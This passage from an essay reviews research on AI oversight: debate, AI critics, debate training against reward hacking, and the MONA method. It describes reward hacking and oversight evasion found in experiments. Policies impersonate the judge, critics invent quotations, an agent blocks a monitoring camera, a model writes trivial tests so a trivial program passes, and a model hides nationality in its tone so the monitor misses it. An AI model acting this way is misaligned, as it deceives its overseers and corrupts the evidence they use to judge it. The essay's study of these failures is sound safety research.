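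The result is less damaging to debate than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so they selected for tricks that work. They also left the opposing side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got to answer the new arguments. A real debater could have pointed out the fallacy. The experiment shows that people's verdicts respond to rhetoric as well as evidence, but it didn't test rebuttal, which is supposed to correct this.

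People can also lack knowledge when nobody has hidden a text from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than four in ten labels were still wrong. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

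The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Human judges' accuracy on related questions the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say this shows that the human benefit carried over, but the statistical test did not support a real effect.

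*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its tests, an AI critic said whether another AI's answer to a coding or logic problem was correct, and a weaker AI judge gave the verdict. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In these pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One judge checked answers for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

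These judges could see the whole problem. When the evidence is hidden, the critic will often know more than the judge, but the judge may be unable to check anything the critic says. A critic is most likely to help when it can point to something the judge can check, such as a verified quotation or the line in a configuration file that disables a test.

All these experiments measured verdicts on finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on the verdicts, which gives it a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Their policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved maths problems and earned reward when a weaker judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text impersonating the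 judge or the critic. With a critic trained to get answers rejected, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability is worth more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed by the invented quotations even though it had both the problem and the solution. Adding a reply from the policy made it more reliable. A judge with neither the originals nor a program like the one that checked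 quotations in the story debates would have no way to catch invented quotations.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A longer task gives an AI more chances to tamper with the evidence before anyone judges the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the reward for doing so. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest return over the whole task, so a harmful early step gains credit from the rewards it makes possible later. With MONA, training favours the action at step t with the highest

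r(t) + approval(t),

where r(t) is the reward for that step alone and approval(t) is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer gives it without seeing what happens next. The AI can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

One test used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The developers want the agent to deliver one box. If that takes 5 steps, the total reward is 0.95. If the agent instead uses one box to block the camera and then delivers both, and this takes 12 steps, the total is 1.88. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this second plan. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for blocking the camera, either at that step or from the later deliveries.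 The overseer only has to see no use for blocking the camera, and doesn't have to recognise it as sabotage.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two-step tasks, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same feedback. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that those tests graded. The feedback on the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

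In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

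MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. A model can still write a program that just outputs the expected test answers, or persuade the overseer that a useless step is valuable. The shopping chatbot's false claim about 8K is one such trick, because a single answer raises the customer's expectations and earns approval. Hindsight feedback is meant to address this problem, but it relies on outcomes, which MONA is designed to ignore.

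Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval again depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they based approval for the summary on the decision that a frozen copy of a model would make after reading it. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this led the frozen model to make higher-scoring decisions. They cite this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. The same problem could arise even with an approver who only makes forecasts. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning how the model would get it.

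So whether to judge an AI by the overseer's forecasts or by outcomes depends on which the AI can more easily corrupt. A shopping chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K, so the outcome is the better guide. An agent that can block the camera controls the evidence of the outcome, so the overseer's forecast is safer.

An AI trained with MONA can't learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned the move under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In the grid experiment, when the researchers made approval less accurate, the agent needed credit for rewards further ahead to finish the task, which made it more likely to block the camera. In January 2025,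 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most of those systems' misbehaviour.

There is little evidence yet on approval learned from data, which larger applications would probably need. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) trained simple classifiers to give approval in the same grid and observed no camera blocking. But the training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and according to the paper, the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The agent may therefore have left the camera unblocked only because it hadn't learned to do the task.

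The four changes affect missing and misleading labels differently:

| Change | What the overseer gains | Supplies missing labels? | Corrects misleading labels? | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | A view of what the advice led to | Only for consequences the simulation covers | Yes, where the simulator is right | Late effects, options not taken, the simulator's own errors |
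| A few thorough labels | Full investigation of some cases | Yes, for the cases investigated | Yes, for the cases investigated | Rare failures outside the sample, and anything experts miss |
| Debate or an AI critic | Evidence and objections found by an AI | Sometimes, when the judge could not otherwise decide | Often, but it can also create new ones | Whatever neither AI reveals or the judge can't check |
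| MONA | Nothing new | No | No, but it removes the reward for earning them through multi-step plans | Tricks within a single step |
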